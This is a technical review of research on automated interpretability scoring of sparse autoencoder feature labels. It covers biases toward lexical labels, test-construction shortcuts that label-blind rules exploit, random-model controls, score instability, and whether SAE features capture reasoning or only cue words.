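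The opposite happened with a feature for words that add something, such as "plus". Its label, which describes logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation because the simulator could pick out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The label scored 0.43 on embedding because the feature fires in sentences about building costs, potato bread and comics, which have little in common with that description.

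### What people prefer

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to judge 81 labels on a total of 700 passages, with at least five passages for each label. The raters chose among four options, from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The average rating for each label had these rank correlations with the automated scores:

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
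|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

These results support fuzzing as a cheap substitute for human judgement, but they are weaker evidence on whether fuzzing favours surface labels. The top option on the scale concerns the activation of the tokens, so it measures the same thing as fuzzing. A correct label for a change of plan might get the third option, "Incomplete explanation but present in the text", if the rater couldn't see why the feature fired on one particular word.

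The scale also seems designed for passages that activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that asking people whether a label fits highly activating inputs measures only recall. A rater who saw five passages containing "don't stop" could give the label "the word 'stop'" the top rating every time. With only 81 labels, the gap between 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection could be due to chance.

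### Fourteen passages in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, use a version of detection as their measure of interpretability. They sample 1,000 features from each SAE and have GPT-4o mini write and test the labels. The test for each feature consists of fourteen sequences of 128 tokens:

- ten random sequences
- two of the sequences that activate the feature most strongly
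- two sequences sampled with probability proportional to activation strength

The score is the accuracy of the predictions, and Karvonen and colleagues mention no balancing. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, the score is

accuracy = (4 × true positive rate + 10 × true negative rate) / 14

A judge that rejects every sequence scores 0.71, compared with 0.5 under balanced accuracy. With the two rates from the invented example about changing plans, the correct label would score 0.85 and the wrong keyword label 0.89. The wrong label still scores higher, but by less than under balanced accuracy, because this formula gives more weight to rejecting random text, which the judge does well with either label.

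The four activating sequences lean towards strong activations, so a label that covers only a feature's strongest activations, such as the one about the concept of a buffer, would lose little or no score. Paulo and colleagues' wider test penalised that label. With fourteen sequences, each answer moves a feature's score by 0.07. Averaging over 1,000 features removes most of that noise from comparisons between SAEs, but not from the score of a single label.

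Longer sequences give the judge more context than Paulo and colleagues' 32 tokens, which should help it recognise concepts that develop over several sentences. Common words are also more likely to appear in longer random sequences. SAEBench's format could therefore favour some abstract labels more than Paulo and colleagues' format does, but Karvonen and colleagues don't report scores that would test this.

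Wang and colleagues change the explainer's instructions as well as the test. They tell the explainer to summarise a topic, style, intent or discourse function, and not to look for a trigger token. The scorer then reads eight passages of 128 tokens and selects those that, taken as a whole, should activate the feature. This approach suits their SAEs, which compute one activation for the entire passage. On an ordinary SAE, the same instructions would tend to produce a theme even for a feature that fires on a single word.

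### Filtering by score

Researchers often keep only the labels that score above a threshold, as Paulo and colleagues suggest. If correct abstract labels score lower than simple ones, filtering will remove more of the abstract labels. A threshold of 0.8 would discard the correct label about changing plans, which scores 0.775, and keep "the word 'wait'", which scores 0.835.

This could affect an analysis in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compares the label words of features that reappear when an SAE is retrained with those of features that don't. To reduce noise from poor labels, the researchers first discarded every feature with a detection score of 0.7 or lower. Paulo and colleagues' median detection score was 0.74, with a quarter of scores at or below 0.63, so the same threshold would have removed between a quarter and half of their labels. If the removed labels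 are more abstract than the rest, the remaining labels will make the dictionary look more lexical than it is. The filter could also have the opposite effect, because it should remove context-blind labels for common words such as "is".

A feature can also score low when its role is clearer from what the model writes next than from the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. Its detection score is 0.6, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove it, even though its effect takes only a few words to describe.

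Meng and colleagues chose training labels with a filter that gives the top mark for consistency only if nearly all of a feature's most active spans share "the same clear local property". A feature that fires on one word would pass easily. But a feature for retractions might fire on "actually" in one passage and "scratch that" in another, and the judge would have to recognise their common function from the nearby text.

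Researchers can use low scores without discarding any features. Paulo and colleagues propose separating poorly explained features so that their labels can be refined. Wang and colleagues include all 1,000 sampled features in their average, even those whose labels match no activating passage. A simple check on any filter would be to read a random sample of the labels it rejects and see whether they are bad or just difficult for the scorer.

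### Scores for different kinds of label

The most direct test would be to sort features by whether they track words or concepts, write an accurate label for each, and compare the two groups' scores. The published results only approximate this test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports moderately higher scores for more specific features, using entropy to measure specificity. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall 0.64, so labels missed activating text more often than they matched non-activating text. The researchers attribute the lower recall to writing labels from the strongest examples and testing them on a wider range. The high precision may partly reflect the test, since a label can look precise when few of the non-activating examples resemble the activating text.

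Paulo and colleagues print eight labels for randomly chosen features that are active in a single sentence, without selecting them for their wording or scores. Averaging the detection and fuzzing scores for each gives this order:

| What the label describes | Layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine third-person pronouns and nouns | 5 | 0.92 |
| A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation | 5 | 0.86 |
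| Adjectives for expertise, such as "skilled" | 0 | 0.86 |
| First-, second- and third-person pronouns | 15 | 0.80 |
| Actions and objects related to online accounts | 20 | 0.73 |
| Nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0 | 0.64 |
| Nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0 | 0.62 |
| Verbs of necessity, ability or opportunity | 40 | 0.61 |

The top four labels all describe fairly small sets of words, although the second also depends on context. The bottom four describe broad categories, two of which are loose collections of nouns rather than abstract concepts. Eight labels from one sentence are far too few to generalise from, but they suggest that labels score higher when they are specific and easy to apply. Surface labels other than vague ones like "various nouns" often have both qualities.

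Scores by layer are better evidence against a simple preference for lexical features. EleutherAI found many context-independent features in the early layers of GPT-2, so if detection and fuzzing mainly rewarded such features, early layers should score highest. But for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that the earliest layers scored lowest and that scores stayed about level after the first few layers. Gemma's early features may be less lexical than GPT-2's, or the explainer may have given them vague labels, as it did for two of the three layer-0 features in the table. Running EleutherAI's scrambling check on the same Gemma features would distinguish these possibilities. It would also provide the missing comparison of scores between context-dependent and context-independent features.

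## Scores that can be earned without reading the label

A score is evidence about a label only if the scorer's answers depend on the label. They could instead depend on how the test was built, just as a student can pass a badly written exam by always choosing the longest answer. Chen searched public test data for such patterns and found simple rules that outscore language models that have read the labels.

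### Patterns in the marks

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests for one SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 activating and five non-activating passages. Chen drew 500 features at random, which had 1,001 stored tests in total. Chen then compared the language models' answers with two rules that use neither the label nor the words of the passage.

The first rule accepts a passage if its middle token is marked. Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth, or middle, token in 91.3% of them. Its software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the middle one. In non-activating passages, it marks tokens at random positions but restarts the random-number generator for each passage, so the marks land in the same places every time, and almost never in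 the middle.

The second rule counts the marks. Non-activating passages have 3.6 on average, and activating passages have 1.9.

| Basis for the answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Number of marks | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the label | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, given the label | 0.812 |

The stored scorers averaged 0.838, so both rules beat them easily.

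The patterns differ between pipelines. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the middle-token rule falls to 0.552. The counting rule still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though on only 12 features. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in non-activating passages, so a rule that rejects any passage with a mark there scores 0.978. SAEBench uses detection, which has no marks, so rules that rely on them can't be used.

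The extra marks may also help vague labels when the scorer does read the label, because every marked token has to fit. Suppose half of all tokens fit a vague label such as "various nouns and related words". A non-activating passage with two random marks would pass 25% of the time, but one with four would pass only about 6% of the time, so the label would look more precise just because of the extra marks.

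Chen's order-only rule for simulation uses the fact that OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. It predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen thought of the rule after examining the data. The result still shows that a simulator can get a fair part of the correlation by recognising the right excerpts, without finding the right tokens in them.

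### Whether the scorers use the patterns

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code, inferring which version Neuronpedia had run. If the marks in non-activating passages were at random positions, the middle token would be marked about 21% of the time (3.6 out of 17), and the middle-token rule could score at most about 0.89. Chen calculates that it would score 0.880, still above the scorers' average of 0.838, but would win on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions of the marks, so its score of 0.969 is more certain.

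A scorer could exploit any rule that scores well, but Chen found little sign that language models exploit the middle token. The evidence comes from the few passages in the first 50 features where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Llama and two Gemini models each accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages whose middle token had no mark, and rejected all five non-activating passages whose middle token had one. Sixteen passages per scorer is a very small sample. The scorers also did somewhat better on features where the counting rule did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have responded to the number of marks, or those features may simply be easier.

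Fine-tuned scorers are more of a worry, because a simulator trained on centred passages can learn a good deal about the test and much less about the labels. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's centred passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that. The model trained with labels fell to 0.193 on passages that were not centred.

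Chen also tested whether centring changes which features score highest. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. For 49 features, its simulation scores on centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on uncentred passages, and of 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always guesses the middle token. Chen had decided before the analysis to count centring as harmful only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first, so the test did not show that centring reorders features. Scores were higher on the centred passages (0.478 against 0.331), but those passages were also shorter. In trials on artificial rankings, the test did not detect harm until centring had a weight of 0.6, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

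Ranking rival labels for one feature matters more here than ranking features. Most of the 49 features had two published labels. The best-scoring label was the same on centred and uncentred passages for 36 features and different for 13, but it differed about as often between two halves of the same set of passages. With about ten passages per feature, the scores could not reliably show which label was better, whatever the effect of centring.

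These patterns are the same for every label, so they do not by themselves favour surface labels. A scorer that used them would give accurate and poor labels more similar scores. Using the patterns might also help some abstract labels. For example, the label "revising a plan after an obstacle" loses points in simulation because it doesn't indicate which token is active, but a simulator that always guessed the middle token wouldn't need that information.

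### Uncentred passages and shuffled labels

To remove the position pattern, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the peak fell at a random position, and added an equal number of random passages. Guessing one fixed position for all features then scored at most 0.015.

On these passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. If the test's construction had produced the score, the wrong labels should have done about as well as the right ones. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than most scorers, fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

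The shuffled-label control rules out a scorer that ignores labels, but it doesn't settle whether a label is too literal, because a shuffled label usually describes something completely different. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after a negation, both the accurate label and "the word 'stop'" would beat a label about salt. A harder test would swap in the label of a feature that fires on similar text, or compare a literal and an abstract label for the same feature on the same passages.

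For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from activating passages onto non-activating ones, so that any rule based only on the marks would score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this remedy mathematically but has not built such a test.

For simulation, Chen splits the correlation r into a part within excerpts and a part between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's mean from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' true and predicted means. η² and η̂² are the shares of variance in the true and predicted activations that lie between excerpts. A simulator that predicted each excerpt's true mean for every token in it would score η, which averages 0.288 on OpenAI's neurons, well above GPT-4's score of 0.160.

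Chen recommends reporting the part of the score within excerpts, because a simulator can earn it only by finding the right tokens. But simulation already favours labels that name a word, and reporting this part alone would strengthen that bias. A simulator given the label "revising a plan after an obstacle" may recognise every excerpt in which a plan changes without knowing which token is active, so nearly all of its score would come from the part between excerpts. Reporting both parts avoids the problem. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037 with the same labels, and about three quarters of that lead came from the part between excerpts.

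### Models that have learned nothing

A scorer can also read a label and correctly give it a high score even though the feature shows nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had four versions: the trained model, the same model before any training, and two with random numbers in place of the trained weights. One of these two kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

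For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model, so the overlap can't be assumed for all models.

The control also helps test whether Llama exploited patterns in the marks. Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's software, in which Chen found that non-activating passages always have a mark in the same place. If their version had this flaw and Llama had exploited it, the control features should have scored well too.

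A model with random weights can produce features with clear labels because each token still has its own embedding. "Trainers" enters the model as the same vector every time, and the random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a direction for it. A feature that fires on "trainers" wherever it appears should get a high score for the label "the word 'trainers'", but that score doesn't show that the model has learned a concept.

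### Single-token features and their scores

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract features than random ones, and they looked for a measure that would show it. They took the passages that activate a feature most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the total activation. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2.

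Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that their features mostly stay tied to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing scores largely did not reflect this difference.

Entropy is a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that fires on "stop" only after a negation has an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context. A feature for the names of the months has an entropy of about 3.6, although a list of twelve words fully describes it. The control features, which have no meaning, had high entropy throughout.

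Among published results, the comparison of entropy with scores comes closest to testing whether fuzzing favours lexical features. In the random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features with higher entropy, meaning their activity was spread more widely over different tokens, tended to score lower. The trained model showed a weaker form of this tendency, and some of its features had both high entropy and high scores.

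Single-token features tend to score higher, but this does not by itself show a bias, because a high-entropy feature, one spread over many tokens, may be harder to describe. In a random model, such a feature probably responds to an arbitrary mixture, so a low score is correct. The trained model also has high-entropy features that score well, which shows that fuzzing can give a high score to a label covering many different words. Demonstrating a bias would require evidence that accurate labels for high-entropy features score lower than equally accurate labels for single-token features.

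Even if the scorer is unbiased, the pattern could influence which units researchers study. If they compare dictionaries by average score, a dictionary with more single-token features will tend to look better.

The random models also show the explainer's behavior unusually clearly, because they have no learned concepts for a label to describe. Heap and colleagues print a random sample of features, including nine from the random versions of the largest model, three from each version. For each of the nine, activation peaks on the same token in the three strongest passages, but most of the labels describe something much broader.

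| Repeated token | Version of the model | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| "trainers" | Before training | People who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| "Stark" | Fully random | People or entities that possess or have authority over something |
| "Christian" | Fully random | Proper nouns, and nouns often related to religion or technology |
| "small" | Random, embeddings kept | Adjectives of size, or nouns described by their size |
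| "papers" | Before training | The word "papers", used of written documents |

The "trainers" passages are about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes, so they aren't all about people who train others. The "Stark" passages include Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark, none of which has an obvious connection to authority. Llama seems to have assigned themes to passages that share only a token. The "small" case is less certain because that version kept the trained model's embeddings, in which words with similar meanings may have similar vectors.

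Nine features are a small sample, and weaker activations on other tokens may explain the odder parts of the labels, such as the units of measurement. Still, this is good evidence that an explainer can write a label more abstract than the feature it describes, and here the abstraction is very unlikely to have come from the model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the reverse experiment, keeping the trained model and randomising parts of the SAE. One version froze the feature directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder instead, which largely fixed in advance which contexts activate each feature. A third let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

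These SAEs reached an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The third version is a weaker test than the other two because it is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, which is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. The language model was fully trained, so Korznikov and colleagues' result concerns what a good score proves about the SAE and doesn't show whether the features or their labels were lexical.

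### The same feature with different passages

Scores also change when researchers alter a setting that should not matter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures the size of these changes using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varies the text corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time.

They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

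ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

A value near 1 means that the same features score high in every run, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
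| Draw of activating passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The sample of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the corpus accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%. A feature may reasonably behave differently on Wikipedia than on computer code, but the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

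This instability is not visible in the averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, but the ten best features on one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The overlap is a coarse measure, because two random lists of ten out of 250 share only 0.4 features on average, but the intraclass correlations also indicate instability. Tests with few passages per feature will always be noisy, and Paulo and colleagues' 200 passages should give steadier results. The study also used a single scorer and one layer of each model.

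The last row is the most useful for surface labels. It shows that simulation and detection scores hardly change when a label is reworded and the passages stay the same. Researchers can therefore compare a literal and an abstract label for one feature fairly well, provided they test both on the same passages. Comparing scores across features is much riskier. If a researcher keeps only features that score above 0.7, many of the borderline cases will depend on which passages happen to be sampled.

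Fuzzing is the exception, with low values even when only the label's wording changes. The researchers conclude that fuzzing responds more to a label's surface wording than to its meaning. If so, two labels with the same meaning could get different scores because of a single word. But the values would also be low if the scorer's answers were noisy, or if fuzzing scores differed little between features. Scoring exactly the same label twice would help separate these explanations.

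An embedding model rated the labels from different runs as very similar even when their scores differed widely, so label similarity doesn't reveal the instability. The labels "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after a negation" are also similar as text but can score 0.5 and 1.0 on hard negatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the test with several draws of passages and reporting how well the results agree.

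### The features that matter most

An average score gives every feature the same weight, but some features contribute much more than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that SAE features should serve as basic units of explanation, which it calls atomic interpretable units, and should match concepts one to one. The features should also cover all the concepts together, each fire on some input, and be few enough on any one input for a person to follow.

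The researchers measure a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands or tens of thousands, supply 7.8% of this total. The researchers sorted features into quarters by average dominance and tested labels from each quarter. For each question, a language model had to rank three examples, with low, medium and high activation, using only the label. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

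Across several hundred SAEs, labels for the most dominant quarter led to the right order 61.8% of the time, against 64.1% for the rest. The average gap is small, but it varies with SAE design. With BatchTopK, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Two of the seven designs showed no significant gap.

The average gap remained when the researchers allowed longer labels, matched features by how often they fire, and changed the explainer and the judge. They also built artificial data with known concepts and scored the features without a language model. Dominant features were again less likely to fire within a single concept. The worse labels therefore seem to be at least partly due to the units, and not only to the explainer.

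Dominant features were also more likely to add nearly the same direction to the model's activations as another feature. Some of these near-duplicates fire in different contexts, which the paper calls feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active usually made the token "aim" more likely, and the two directions had very similar effects on the model's output.

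An explainer working from the activating text would probably label one feature "definite articles" and the other "possessive determiners". Both labels would be accurate about when the features fire and could score well, but neither would show that the two features do almost the same thing.

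## Whether the discovered features are themselves lexical

If features respond to words, many labels would name words even with a perfect explainer and scorer. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that features often respond to words. Their example is a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They think language models probably encode richer meaning, and that SAEs fail to recover it because of how researchers train SAEs.

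A lexical label is weak evidence that the feature itself is lexical, because the explainer may have introduced the focus on surface wording. Stronger evidence comes from changing the text and observing how the feature's activation responds, or from changing how the SAE learns and checking whether different features appear.

### Why sparsity could favour a cue word

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep a word and lose the reasoning around it. In their simplified model, every piece of reasoning text produces an activation vector

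h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a direction that all the reasoning texts share, such as one for the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs between the texts. It varies randomly and equally across k − 1 other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so b sets the overall size of the variation. All k directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary contains exactly these directions, so the SAE has every direction it needs to rebuild h.

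The SAE chooses feature strengths z to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where W is the dictionary. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the strengths (ignoring their signs). With directions at right angles, each strength has its own simple solution: reduce it by λ/2, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. The variation has a fixed total size, so each of its directions gets only about b/√(k − 1). As k grows, nearly all of these small strengths fall below the threshold.

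Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared strength left in the k − 1 directions is at most b²Ψ(u), where

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

Their proof also contains an exact expression, which gives smaller values than the bound:

| Directions of variation (k − 1) | λ/b | u | Bound on the share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
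| 100 | 1 | 5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

When the penalty λ equals b, spreading the variation over 100 directions eliminates it. When the penalty is a tenth as large, 42% of the variation survives, and the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. Eliminating the variation completely requires a penalty that stays large relative to it.

Ma and colleagues also prove a version for SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths. This version limits the share kept to K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2). For K = 20, the bound is above 1, and so has no effect, until the variation covers about 300 directions. At 1,000 directions it is 0.34. Most of the SAEs in their experiments instead penalise the number of active features, and neither version describes those SAEs exactly.

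The theory's most important assumption is that everything except the cue varies randomly, so reasoning has no common direction inside the language model. Mathematically, v₁ is just a direction that stays the same from text to text, and it need not represent a word. If all revisions of a plan shared a direction of their own, the SAE would keep it for the same reason that it keeps "wait". The theory therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no common direction, but it doesn't establish whether real reasoning has one. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational, and turn to experiments.

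### Inserting words into ordinary text

They first looked for "reasoning features" in a common way, by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each of 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general text, all up to 64 tokens long. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread, and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations that varied the model, layer, reasoning dataset and, in a few cases, the ranking method.

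These candidates are not a random sample of the dictionary. Step-by-step reasoning differs from web text in style and in thought, so the comparison picks up both differences. Taking the highest activation on any single token also favours features with one sharp peak.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activate it most on average and inserted a few of them into general text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, or inserting short phrases. They then compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by the method that had the strongest effect. Pooling their 14 main configurations gives these shares:

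| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of features | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% | 10–55% |

Their headline figure, that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to a few inserted tokens, is the sum of the first three rows. It therefore includes small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with insertions activates the feature more strongly than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. At a d of 0.8, it would be 71%. A rate of 56% is weak evidence that a feature is lexical, so the first row is a better guide than the total.

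The headline range also leaves out some of the 22 configurations. In the two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of candidates responded, but only 1% to 8% did so strongly. When Ma and colleagues ranked the features of one Gemma 3 model in two other ways, 95% and 96% responded. The candidates therefore look much more lexical with some models and SAEs than with others.

Using the strongest of eight effects raises the risk of false positives only slightly. With 500 passages of each kind, a feature should exceed 0.2 by chance on at least one method less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that adding stray words might disturb a feature whatever the words are. Putting tokens at the front was the most effective method for about 70% of features in the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared methods. Their procedure includes no comparison with random tokens, which would show how much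 of the effect is due to the particular words.

A feature that tracked reasoning would probably also respond to "therefore", because the word is good evidence that someone is reasoning. The test therefore shows that words can raise a feature's activity, but not that they account for all of it. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 with insertions and 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted words closed about a third of the gap. Measured by the means (417, 550 and 558), they closed nearly all of it, but a few very active features could dominate the means. Fewer candidates responded in this configuration than in any of the other 13 main ones, so the words may close more of the gap in those.

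### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the features with negligible effects from each main configuration, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to show that they were not reasoning features. Gemini read a feature's most activating tokens and passages and guessed what it detects. It then tried to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that still activated the feature to at least half its maximum, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below 5% of the maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

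It classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features that Ma and colleagues tested in three further models.

A feature that tracks reasoning well but imperfectly would usually fail this test. Suppose a feature behaves correctly on 90% of Gemini's attempts, which would make it a good detector by most standards. If the attempts are independent, Gemini would still find three counterexamples of each kind about 79% of the time.

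The procedure also has no positive control, a feature that ought to pass. Ma and colleagues could have run the same search on a feature already known to follow some concept across many wordings, or on artificial activations built to track reasoning. If those had passed, zero out of 248 would be strong evidence. Without them, we can't tell whether the SAEs lack reasoning features or almost nothing could satisfy the criteria.

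Failing the test doesn't make a feature lexical either. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to passages that set a goal and then list what must happen first. Gemini's counterexamples include a passage about hikers who need to get along a steep ridge before they can cross a mountain pass, which Gemini classifies as text without reasoning. But Wang and colleagues count planning as one of their five kinds of reasoning and define it as organising actions toward a goal, which is close to what the hikers are doing.

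Another feature responds to first-person planning, such as "First, I need to". It stopped activating when Gemini rewrote the passages to keep the conclusions but remove the "I" and the announced steps. We would expect this from a feature for someone describing their own plan. "Reasoning" is too broad a label for this feature, but "the word 'first'" would be too narrow. Results like these are evidence against overly abstract labels at least as much as they are evidence of lexical features.

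A simpler result supports Ma and colleagues' doubts without relying on Gemini. They selected candidate features separately on two reasoning datasets, one of hard math problems and one of general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 shared only 11 to 32 features. A general reasoning feature should appear on both lists, so most candidates probably reflect the subject or style of one dataset.

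They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. A model could still represent reasoning across many features, in which case it would be inaccurate to label any one of them as reasoning.

### How much activity falls on a few tokens

Ma and colleagues also measured how lexical each feature is, without inserting anything, by calculating the share of its total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. A feature that fires only on "stop" would score 1, while one that fires across many words would score much lower.

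In Gemma 3 4B, this share was lowest in the middle layers and higher in the early and late ones. That fits the usual view that early layers process the current word and late layers prepare the next one. A survey of labels from a single layer can therefore make the whole model look more or less lexical than it is. Ma and colleagues chose middle-to-late layers because they thought these were the most likely to contain reasoning features.

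Among their candidates, between 30% and 78% had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens, depending on the configuration. But this measure and the insertion test disagree about which features are lexical:

| Reasoning dataset | Over half the activation on 30 tokens | Responded to inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 42% | 78% |
| General questions | 71% | 70% |

These are averages over the seven main model-and-layer combinations. The candidates from general questions look much more tied to particular tokens, but slightly fewer of them respond when those tokens appear elsewhere. The clearest case is layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, where the candidates from mathematics had the lowest average concentration, yet 90% of them responded to insertions.

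Concentration depends on the text as well as the feature. If every passage in a dataset repeats phrases such as "I need to", even a feature for planning will have most of its activity on a few tokens. The insertion test can instead hide how broad a feature is, because a feature that normally fires on hundreds of words may respond to any three of them. The evidence that a feature is lexical is much stronger when it scores as lexical on both measures than on only one.

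### Training on spans of text

If SAEs learn lexical features because they reconstruct one token's activations at a time, training them on longer stretches of text should produce fewer such features. Wang and colleagues tested this on activations from Qwen3.5-9B, using chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE receives the average of the activation vectors in a chunk and reconstructs that average. Cross-Chunk receives the same average but predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which the language model processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both.

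Averaging over a chunk of text weakens isolated cues. In a 128-token chunk, a word that appears once contributes 1/128 of its original strength, while something present at every token keeps its full strength. Words and formatting that recur throughout the chunk still remain in the average, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee abstract features.

Wang and colleagues then drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and used their rubric to count the high-level ones. The rubric excludes any feature that a surface rule can explain.

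| SAE | What it learns to do | High-level features |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Rebuild each token's activations | 17.2% |
| Temporal | The same, with some features steady across neighbouring tokens | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | Rebuild the average of a chunk | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | Rebuild the average and predict the neighbour's | 29.5–34.4% |

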